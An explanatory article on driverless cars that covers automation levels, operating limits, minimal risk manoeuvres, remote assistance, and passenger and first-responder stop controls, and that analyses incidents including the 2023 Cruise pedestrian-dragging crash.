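# Stop buttons, remote oversight and operating limits in driverless cars

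## What replaces the driver's control in a driverless car?

A driverless car carries people or goods on public roads with nobody aboard whose job is to drive. In an ordinary car, the driver watches the road, judges what other people are about to do, and corrects the car when it drifts or goes too fast. The driver can also stop at any moment, or decide not to set out in freezing fog. Without a driver, all of this depends on software, remote staff, a passenger, or rules that engineers wrote before the car left the depot.

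People often use "control" for everything a driver does, but the word has different meanings in engineering, law and everyday speech. For that reason, the main standard in the field, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, warns against the term. It instead divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort covers choices in traffic, such as changing lanes or picking a speed, and operational effort covers split-second corrections of steering and braking. Tactical and operational effort together make up what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which the machine takes over.

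The definition of the driving task excludes strategic effort, so a system can perform the entire task without having any part in the decision to start a trip. In a fleet of driverless taxis, the company makes that decision. It puts each car into service and may automate much of the planning.

### The levels of automation

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole dynamic driving task without a human driver. J3016 defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and uses this term only for systems at Levels 3 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here.

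At Level 2 the car steers and sets its own speed, but a human driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. The safety engineer Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the system need not give any warning, so the driver is supposed to notice the problem unaided. At Level 3 the system does all the driving and the person may stop watching, but must stay ready to take over. When the system has a fault or nears the limits of the conditions it can handle, it issues a "request to intervene" and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person responds. At Level 4 the system handles these situations itself, and nobody has to supervise it or answer a request. Level 5 would do the same without restrictions on roads or weather, except in conditions that a competent human driver couldn't handle either.

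| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and sets the speed? | System | System | System |
| Who watches the road and responds? | Human driver | System | System |
| Who acts when the system cannot go on? | Human driver | Human, usually after a request | System |
| What happens when a user asks the system to disengage? | It disengages at once | It disengages at once | It may delay |

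A Level 4 system may delay handing over control if a user asks for it in the middle of a tight curve, because an abrupt handover could cause a crash. Level 4, at which the human can leave the driver's seat, is also the first level at which a human's request need not take effect immediately.

Some Level 3 cars could also be called driverless, because J3016 allows the driver's seat to be empty if a person elsewhere is ready to take over at short notice by wireless link. Level 4 is the lowest level at which nobody has to be ready to take over.

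According to SAE International, no test can establish a system's automation level, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. Koopman points out that a Level 4 test car with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with a supervising driver can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both a person watches the automation and is supposed to intervene. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels, remains the prevalent scheme despite complaints about its clarity, and that a clearly better one is hard to propose.

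### Operating limits and the minimal risk manoeuvre

Unlike a Level 5 car, a Level 4 car has operating limits. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the conditions in which the makers designed the system to drive, such as roads, weather, speed and time of day. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must be met at the same time. A clear road at noon is outside the limits if it lies beyond the service area, and so is a familiar street in thick fog if the limits exclude fog. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a company may also set them for business reasons.

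Level 3 and Level 4 systems are supposed to check whether conditions are within their operating limits, and not start if they aren't. This is the nearest equivalent to a driver deciding to stay home in bad weather. One reason to leave the check to the machine is that drivers supervising Level 2 cars have often left the automation on in places it was never meant for. Koopman asks how a driver would know when worn lane paint has become too faint for a camera, or when heavy haze has turned into light fog.

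When a Level 4 car reaches a limit or develops a serious fault, it has to bring itself to a stop with as little risk as it can manage. J3016 calls this response "fallback". The more common name, "minimal risk manoeuvre", comes from European Union rules and other technical standards, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). The manoeuvre ends in a stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the car may pull onto the shoulder, drive back to its depot, or halt in its lane.

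"Minimal" here means the lowest risk achievable at that moment, which may still be considerable, so Brettin and colleagues avoid calling the result a safe state.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compiled nearly 30 reasons for a car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are failures of the car or its connections, such as a broken sensor, a software error or a lost radio link. Others are external, such as flooding, flash ice, local fog or roadworks with unusual signs. The list also includes events that the designers never considered, including odd behaviour by the passengers. Under the EU rules that they describe, a fully automated car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause has gone.

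A minimal risk manoeuvre needs a working system. If the computers fail completely, or the backup power fails as well, the car can no longer look for a shoulder or choose a gap in traffic. A simpler function of the vehicle may then bring it to a controlled stop wherever it is. J3016 calls this last resort a "failure mitigation strategy" and distinguishes it from the minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Assistance and driving from a distance

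J3016 uses the term "remote driving" when a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. In remote assistance, the car's own system keeps driving, and a distant person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage.

A remote assistant can change what a driverless car does without driving it. If the car stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the system that it may proceed. The assistant can also mark out a new path around roadworks, which the system follows while still watching for pedestrians. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle.

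The boundary between remote driving and remote assistance is harder to draw when a remote employee mostly watches. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote driving to include both steering and braking from beyond line of sight and monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. It states in a note that remote assistance excludes such intervention. Under these definitions, an employee who watches a live video feed, ready to stop the car, is a remote driver even if they never have to intervene.

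### Two families of features

Two kinds of features replace the driver's control, and they differ in when people make the decisions. Run-time features let someone act while the car is on the road. They include monitoring (watching what the car does), intervention (changing what it does next) and deactivation (taking it out of service). Design-time features are decisions people make in advance and build into the car, such as its operating limits, a speed cap, and the gap it must leave to the vehicle ahead.

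An imagined trip illustrates both. On a wet evening, a woman orders a driverless taxi to a hotel across town. The shortest route uses a motorway, but motorways are outside this fleet's operating limits, so the software plans a route through the streets. The rain is within the limits, so the car sets off. On the ring road the posted limit is 60 km/h, but the company has capped its cars at 50. When a van pulls in ahead, the car drops back until the gap is two seconds, or about 28 metres. Engineers and managers made all of these choices months before the trip.

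A driverless car might stop at a lane full of traffic cones and send a question and its camera images to a remote assistant, who approves a path around the cones. This is monitoring and intervention at run time, while the car is operating. The passenger can also intervene at run time by pressing a stop button, for example if she smells smoke.

Near the river, the fog becomes thicker than the operating limits allow. The car pulls into a lay-by and stops in a minimal risk condition. A staff member speaks to the passenger, sends another taxi by a clearer route, and deactivates the first car until a colleague can collect it. If the fog had spread over the whole city, the company might have called in all its cars at once.

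These types of control depend on each other more than grouping them separately suggests. A limit on driving in fog protects people only if the car detects the fog when it occurs. A remote assistant can choose only from the actions that engineers have already built into the system.

### Stopping distance

Several of these features come down to one piece of arithmetic: how far a car travels between the moment when it ought to stop and the moment when it has stopped. For a car at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a steady deceleration b, the stopping distance d is

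d = v·t + v²/(2b)

The first term is the distance the car covers at speed v before braking starts. The second is the distance it covers while braking. A car that slows steadily from v to zero takes v/b seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b).

A speed cap is a powerful design-time feature because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If its brakes act after a one-second delay and slow it at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it covers 13.9 metres before braking and another 16.1 metres during it, 30 metres in all. On a slippery road that allows only half the deceleration, the total rises to 46 metres. At 30 km/h on the dry road, it falls to 14 metres, less than half the distance at 50 km/h.

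The delay term matters most when a human has to act. It includes the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. For a remote operator, it also includes the time that images and commands take to travel. Koopman, writing about drivers who supervise Level 2 cars, says that human responses take a fraction of a second at best but can easily take tens of seconds in complicated situations. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres during a ten-second delay.

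### Driverless services in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now common in several American cities, and most of what the public knows about them comes from one company, Alphabet's Waymo. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report based on unnamed sources and relayed in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The 4,000 figure looks about right, since Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and only dozens in Denver.

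By late October, Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*), up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo otwiera robotaksówki dla nastolatków w sześciu miastach USA*). The second article also lists Motional, Tesla and Zoox as expanding rivals. The leading example in China is Baidu's Apollo service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that California alone accounted for 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September. Nearly half the miles the cars now drive there are without a passenger, according to the same article, which means nobody is inside to press a stop button.

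Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how well a stop button or a remote assistant works on the rare occasion when someone needs one.

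The operating limits on these services can also tighten. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways after two incidents. In one of them, three cars drove into an active construction zone. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

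## Who can press stop, and what does the button do?

Passengers in most driverless taxis can ask the car to stop, but the driving software chooses where and when. Safety monitors, company employees who watch the car during a trip, have had a quicker control that stops it in its lane. Police officers and firefighters can keep a stationary car from driving off by opening a door, but they usually need the company's help to move it.

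The emergency stop on a factory machine is simpler than the one in a driverless car. A worker who sees a sleeve caught in a conveyor belt hits a red button, and the belt loses power. The button stays down until someone releases it, and the belt then needs a separate command to start again. Nobody has to decide where the belt should stop, because most machines are safe when they stand still, though a crane with a load in the air is an exception. A car may be moving fast in traffic, and without power it could not steer itself out of the way. Once stopped, it may also be in danger or in somebody's way. A driverless car therefore normally carries out a manoeuvre to stop instead of just cutting its power.

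*A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, by Strauß, Pinke and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Continental, describes how emergency buttons work in shuttles like those the company has developed. Passengers can press a button in the cabin to trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre when the vehicle has not recognised a problem. The manoeuvre depends roughly on speed. Below 15 km/h, the shuttle stops applying steering force and brakes to a standstill. At city speeds, up to 70 km/h, it stops in its own lane, following a steering and braking profile that engineers set in advance. On faster roads, it should head for the emergency lane.

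### What passengers can do

When Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, riders had one on-screen button to make the car pull over and another to make it stop in its lane, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025). The controls are different in Tesla's newer Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The table compares the Cybercab's controls with those of Waymo and of Zoox, an Amazon company whose taxis also have no steering wheel. Its sources are the companies' instructions to riders: Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), Waymo's *In-car features* and Zoox's *Rider Manual*.

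| Control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Waymo: "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The car looks for a safe spot and stops there. The rider can cancel the request, and support staff may call to check. |
| Zoox: "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | Support staff confirm the request with the rider. The car then pulls over at the first safe opportunity. |
| Zoox: emergency call button overhead | The button calls support staff, who can ask the car to pull over or alert the emergency services. |
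| Cybercab: "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can. |
| Cybercab: Stop button overhead | The button requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support staff. |
| Cybercab: door lever, pulled up fully | The car ends the trip and stops in its lane. At highway speeds it may pull over instead. |

No control in the table cuts the power or works the brakes directly. The Cybercab's Stop button looks most like an emergency stop, but pressing it requests the same manoeuvre as the icon on the screen, which may take a while on a highway. In a Zoox, the rider's request goes through a person, and the company warns that the call may take a moment to connect.

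A Cybercab passenger who needs the quickest stop has to open the door while the car is moving. A light pull on the door lever does nothing during a ride, but a full pull releases the latch mechanically, and the car stops in its lane when the door opens. Tesla reserves this for imminent danger or for a car that has not stopped after a request to pull over.

Tesla's instructions could also be clearer about when to use each way of stopping. Tesla recommends "Pull Over" for situations that are not immediately dangerous, but further down the same page it warns riders not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger. It is unclear whether the warning covers only the lever or every way of ending a trip early, so a passenger who merely feels sick would have reason to hesitate before using "Pull Over".

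Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel, but passengers aren't allowed to use it. According to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, the ride stops if anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the controls. This guards against tampering, and it also means that a passenger can stop the ride but can't take over the driving.

Stopping is of little use to a passenger when the threat comes from outside the car. A human driver would probably try to get away if somebody were banging on the window, but the riders described in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* could not simply order the car to leave. They could call for help, change their destination or ask the car to pull over. An older Waymo help page warned that the car might stay where it was until the police arrived.

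### False presses and access for disabled riders

A stop control has to be easy to find in an emergency and hard to set off by accident, and these aims conflict. Lucy Greco, an accessibility expert who is blind, ran into this conflict in a Zoox taxi in Las Vegas. The only Braille in the cabin was on the overhead emergency button, and when she ran her fingers over it to read the label, the light pressure placed a call to support staff, who asked her not to activate it again except in an emergency. Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb*, a first-hand account on the blog of a company that sells accessibility software, also reports that the cabin gave no spoken guidance and that Greco had no obvious way to find the button that starts the ride. Both that button and "Pull Over" are on the touchscreens.

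Her mistake did little harm, because the Zoox button only makes a call. If it had stopped the car in its lane, the same touch could have left the taxi standing in traffic. This is a good reason to put a person or a second step between the button and the brakes, but the extra step takes time in a real emergency. It may also exclude some passengers. Zoox staff confirm a pull-over through the car's speakers, which doesn't help a deaf passenger, although riders can also text the company. The Cybercab's lever needs a firm upward pull, and its Stop button is on the ceiling, so both could be difficult for someone with weak hands or limited reach.

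Companies discourage misuse mostly through warnings and terms of service. Zoox forbids riders from testing the vehicle or the service during a trip, and Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a serious accident. Waymo lets riders cancel a pull-over if they tapped the button by mistake.

A passenger who is asleep or unconscious cannot press the stop button, and the two conditions can look the same from outside. Austin recorded 99 "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Most of the sleepers did not need to go to hospital.

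### Tesla's safety monitors

During the first months of the Austin service, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat. Because these rides were supervised, they are evidence of what a person with a stop control can do, not of how the cars run on their own. Early videos showed employees gripping a handle beside the seat, possibly because it had an emergency function, but Engadget could not confirm this. A video from the first days of the service showed that the on-screen stop control worked.

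In a video that was circulating by 24 June 2025, a Robotaxi is pulling over to drop off its passenger while a UPS delivery truck, with its reversing lights on, backs into the same space. The car keeps going until the monitor taps "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and it halts before the two vehicles touch. Futurism (2025) credited the monitor with preventing a collision. The monitor was well placed to do so, because they were sitting a few feet from the windscreen, the manoeuvre was slow, and braking was the right response.

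On another ride, a Robotaxi could not complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. Braking could not help, so the monitor had to get out, walk round to the driver's seat and drive. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* argues that Tesla put the monitor in the passenger seat for appearances. Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla, and its view of the company's motives is speculation. But its practical point is sound, because a person in the driver's seat can do everything the monitor could do and can also steer, accelerate and reverse.

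In Las Vegas in November 2017, a small driverless shuttle with an attendant aboard approached a truck that was backing into an alley. The shuttle detected the truck and slowed down. It was moving at less than 1 mph when the attendant pressed the emergency stop, according to *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The truck kept reversing and hit the shuttle. No one was hurt.

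Stopping the taxi in Austin removed the danger because the taxi was moving into the truck's path. In Las Vegas the truck was moving into the shuttle's path, and a stationary shuttle was easier to hit. The attendant could have used the hand-held controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle, as KNPR's *Feds* (2019) reported, but it was out of reach. The NTSB found that the truck driver's manoeuvre was the probable cause and that the attendant's inability to take manual control contributed. Keolis, which ran the shuttle, later allowed attendants to keep the controller with them throughout a trip, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019).

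A stop button is useful only to someone who can reach it. Strauß and colleagues point out that a violent swerve or jolt can throw a standing operator away from the button, and that an operator's attention is likely to wander when the system works well. They used the operator's reaction time to calculate the minimum distance their prototype shuttle had to keep from objects. They also gave the operator's commands priority over all others.

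Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat when it extended the Austin service to highways on 1 September 2025. Higher speeds are an obvious reason, since stopping in a highway lane is far more dangerous than stopping on a side street. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* gives another reason, a Texas law with stricter requirements for driverless services that took effect the same day. In Electrek's view, a supervisor behind the wheel made the service Level 2 and so kept it outside those requirements. Having someone in the driver's seat does not by itself make a car Level 2, because a Level 4 test car can have a safety driver too. Tesla's trips with a monitor in that seat provide little evidence about cars without one, because the monitor could take the wheel.

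Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that by January 2026 some of the Austin taxis had no employee inside, but monitors were following them in other cars. These monitors cannot touch the taxi's screen or wheel, so any command to stop would have to travel over a wireless link.

### When braking hard causes the injury

Stopping a vehicle abruptly can hurt the people inside it. On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle from the French company EasyMile was carrying two passengers and a safety operator through Linden, a residential area of Columbus, Ohio. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the shuttle had just left a pick-up point when it braked without warning. It was travelling at only 7.1 mph (about 11 km/h), but one passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical care, according to *EasyMile suspends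 tests following passenger injury* (Muir, 2020).

Five days later the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that it had suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the shuttles could still use the roads without passengers. A review found that an internal safety mechanism had triggered the stop, and in May NHTSA set out conditions for lifting the suspension. EasyMile maintained that braking had been "the safest response", according to Smart Cities Dive (2020).

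Even at 11 km/h, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops a vehicle in about half a second and 0.8 metres, while a passenger without a seat belt keeps moving forward. Gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared would be much easier on the passenger, but it would take about two seconds and 3.1 metres, which is too far if a child has stepped out two metres ahead.

The difference in stopping distance between hard and gentle braking grows with speed. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 16 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but needs 48 metres at 2. If the button has only one effect, designers must choose between hard and gentle braking in advance, without knowing why someone will press it. The passenger may have seen a cyclist under the front wheel or may just want to get out. Two separate controls, such as "pull over" and "stop in lane", at least let the passenger signal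 which kind of stop they need. Seat belts make hard braking safer for riders, and both Zoox and Tesla require riders to buckle up before a trip can start. However, belts don't protect the driver behind, who may not expect the car to stop.

### How police and firefighters immobilise a car

The simplest way to keep a stationary Waymo from driving off is to open one of its doors. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguars, the car will not drive itself while a door is open, while it is in Park or has its parking brake on, or after an airbag has deployed. If the doors are locked, responders can call Waymo to unlock them, or break a window if there is no time. At least one door should stay open until someone has turned the car off or cut a cable to its 12-volt supply.

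When a Waymo car is in autonomous mode, nobody inside can work the gear selector or parking brake by hand, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off. Police and other responders first have to get the car into manual mode, which requires authorisation from Waymo's staff. The disengage buttons on the steering wheel only open a call to those staff, who may ask for proof of identity. Digital Trends reported that some of Waymo's earlier minivans had an emergency stop button, and 9to5Google (2019) reported that the company's 2019 guide described a combination of steering-wheel buttons for reaching manual mode.

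Tesla asks responders to follow a longer sequence. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for its Model Y taxis, and Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) give much the same steps:

1. Ask Tesla's support staff to immobilise the car.
2. "Cage" it, which means blocking it in front, behind and at the sides with something its cameras can see.
3. Chock the wheels.
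4. Open a door or unbuckle a passenger's seat belt, either of which should make the car park.

The door should then stay open, because the car may otherwise start driving itself again.

As a last resort, responders can cut the First Responder Loop, a low-voltage cable, to disconnect the high-voltage battery from the motor. This is the nearest equivalent to the red button in a factory, but it is much slower to use. The main loop is under the hood, and if a Cybercab still has power, responders have to ask Tesla to open the hood remotely. A second loop is behind the interior trim near the right-hand seat. To shut down all the electrics, responders also have to cut a battery cable and wait two minutes. Doing so disables the speakers and microphones they use to talk to Tesla.

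Only Zoox staff can switch off autonomous mode in the company's vehicles, remotely or at the scene. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells responders to look at the indicator lights on the ends of the vehicle, which are green while it is driving itself, and to call Zoox to confirm that it has stopped safely. If the vehicle cannot move under its own power, a tow truck has to remove it, preferably on a flatbed.

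Restarting is also up to the companies. Once a Model Y taxi has left autonomous mode, a Tesla employee has to review the incident and switch the mode back on. After a traffic stop, Waymo's staff can ask the police whether the car may carry on.

Emergency responders often need to move a driverless car that has already stopped and is in their way. In March 2026 a Waymo attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned the QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff and got in after about 30 seconds. He needed nearly another minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had found another route, and the police reported no serious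 consequences.

Identity checks protect cars from thieves but can add to such delays. Before Tesla lets a responder drive a Model Y taxi, the person must be in uniform and ready to show a badge to a camera on the door pillar. In June 2026 a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, and a remote employee added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification. This account comes from OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, so its details need some caution. The wider problem is well documented. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* reported that NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies in July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. An officer facing a Cybercab or a Zoox could not do what the officer in Austin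 did, because neither has a steering wheel.

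## Is a stopped car a safe car?

A stopped car cannot run into anybody, but other vehicles can run into it, and it can block an ambulance. The minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops a driverless car when it cannot or should not go on, therefore removes only some of the risk. The remaining risk depends largely on where the car stops and what happens next.

### How the car chooses where to stop

The manoeuvre begins when the car's software detects a reason to end the trip, and that reason affects what the car can still do. A car that reaches a fog bank with all its equipment working can look for a lay-by, but one that has lost its forward cameras may only be able to brake.

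The software then has to pick a stopping place that the car can still reach. Braking straight ahead needs little more than working brakes, but on a bend it takes the car out of its lane. To stop within the lane, the car must still be able to steer and detect the lane. Stopping on the shoulder demands the most, because the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is free, and watch the traffic beside and behind while moving across. This takes time, during which the fault may get worse.

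Continental's shuttles choose between these stops mainly by speed. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. Cruise (2024) included the scale in a filing to California's regulators:

| Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1. Harmless fault | Drives normally for the rest of the shift |
| 2. Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
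| 3. Reduced driving performance | Pulls over at a safe place beside the road |
| 4. Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually, using the backup system to steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5. Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The scale is sensible, because a badly damaged car should not spend a minute looking for somewhere to park. But it also means that cars with the most serious faults tend to stop where it is least safe.

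Brettin and colleagues (2026) argue that a car which brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless. To minimise risk, the car has to perceive them and work out which path is least risky.

### The danger from behind

A motorway lane is usually the worst place to stop, because other vehicles approach at high speed. Kröger and Brettin rate the hard shoulder as the least risky place in most cases, though it can become unsafe as traffic changes. In towns, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. Kröger and Brettin based these rankings on their own judgement rather than crash data.

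The braking itself can also cause a crash. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a remotely driven car loses its radio link. Many designs immediately brake to a standstill. The driver behind sees no red light or child in the road, so has no reason to expect a sudden stop.

The researchers used drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit and picked out moments when one vehicle was clearly following another. They used about 186,000 of these moments as starting points for simulations in which the front vehicle lost its link and braked at 3.41 metres per second squared, a compromise between everyday and emergency braking. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and could brake just as hard. The researchers repeated the simulations with the front vehicle braking half as hard. The ranges below cover two models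 of the driver behind, one that brakes at a constant rate and one that adjusts to the gap and the speed.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Scenes ending in a collision | Scenes ending in a collision if the front vehicle brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 21 metres. If the front car brakes half as hard, the necessary gap shrinks to about 4 metres, because the driver behind can make up for reacting late by braking harder. But the front car then needs 57 metres to stop instead of 28, and with nobody steering, it may leave its lane or hit something ahead.

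The percentages are not crash rates, because many of the scenes come from successive video frames of the same two vehicles and the simulation does not cover how often links fail. It also leaves out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, which could prevent many of the collisions or make them less severe. The results still show that braking in a straight line is not safe by default, even in a town. The study concerns remote driving, but the same arithmetic applies to any driverless car that brakes for a reason other drivers cannot see.

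### Remote help only where the car can stop alone

The later paper by Brettin and colleagues starts with a common use of remote staff. A driverless car reaches roadworks outside its operating limits and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link fails halfway, the car has to stop by itself. But the system that must stop it is the same one that called for help because it could not handle the roadworks.

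Under one proposal, companies would use remote driving and remote assistance only where the car can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. Remote operation would then have its own operating limits. These could be wider than the automated driving system's limits if the car had a separate system built only to stop safely, since that is a narrower task than driving all the way through the roadworks.

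One advantage is that a company would no longer have to show that its radio link is almost perfectly reliable, which it could hardly do because the link depends on phone masts and network traffic outside its control. The drawback is that remote staff could no longer help a car out of every difficulty. The stopping system would also have to handle some conditions that engineers had excluded as too hard for the automated driving system.

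Brettin and colleagues accept these limits and suggest that emergencies, such as rescues in natural disasters, might justify exceptions. They support this with a worked example, not road tests. The proposal also departs from ISO 23793-1, an international standard that treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system itself.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre with a woman trapped underneath it. The crash is weak evidence of how today's cars would behave, but it is unusually well documented because Cruise published two reports on it, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both and supplied the data. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) drew more critical conclusions from the same material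 in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan. It hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking, and its driver later fled.

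The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of the car. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after it struck her.

A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

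Exponent traced this second movement to two errors. The car's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by where on the car the impact was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore classed the crash as a side collision and chose to stop in the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but its digital map marked that lane's edge incorrectly.

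The car never recognised that somebody was underneath it, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Without that fault, according to Koopman, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

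Exponent and Koopman both rely on a calculation that, to stop in time, the car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the first impact, at about the moment the woman landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the impact. Koopman stresses that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed, and that it had missed earlier signs of danger.

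Exponent and Koopman agree about the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car did what it was programmed to do after a side collision, but there had been no side collision. It pulled over, which is usually better than blocking a lane but in this case was much worse. The safety of an automatic stop therefore depends on how accurately the car has identified what just happened.

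The next day, Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

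California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful".

### Moving again after a stop

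The Cruise car restarted before anyone could check whether it should. EU rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone, and Kröger and Brettin examine what confirming this would involve for a remote operator.

The operator first has to find out why the car stopped, whether its equipment still works, how the passengers are, and what the surrounding traffic is doing. Most of this information comes from the car's own sensors, which may be the part that failed. The operator must then decide whether the car should rejoin the traffic, stay where it is, or drive with reduced capabilities to a better place.

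Moving a stopped car can make things worse. The remote link may drop halfway through the move, or a faulty car may swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have got used to steering round a stationary car may not expect it to set off. If leaving the car where it is is also dangerous, the operator may have no acceptable option.

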